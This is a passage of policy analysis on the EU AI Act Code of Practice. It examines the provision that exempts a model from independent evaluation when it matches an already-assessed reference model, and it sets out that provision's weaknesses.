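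The developer has to apply these conditions to each risk separately and leave a margin for uncertainty. The code specifies four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A successor could therefore meet the conditions for harmful manipulation but not for cyberattacks.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk before or after release. This could save considerable time, since Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The developer may also be exempt from publishing a summary of its safety report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But it still has to justify the model's status to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything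 it skipped.

The benchmark condition will exclude most new frontier models, because they are usually more capable than their predecessors. The provision is better suited to a smaller or cheaper model that performs no better than one already assessed. The code doesn't require the two models to share weights, so a developer could use the provision for a model retrained from scratch, but the new architecture or training might count as a relevant difference.

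A weakness of the provision is that an exemption could depend on a model that nobody has audited to the code's standard. Any model released before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having passed the full assessment, as long as the developer knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Samwald and colleagues require developers to describe how the new model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies differ from those of their other models, and they want evaluators to have access to activations where appropriate. They do not require a comparison of the two models' internals, but a diff could provide evidence about the third condition. If it reveals a dangerous new tendency, the developer can no longer claim to know of no relevant difference, but the developer can still make that claim if the diff finds nothing, even if it was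 likely to miss one.
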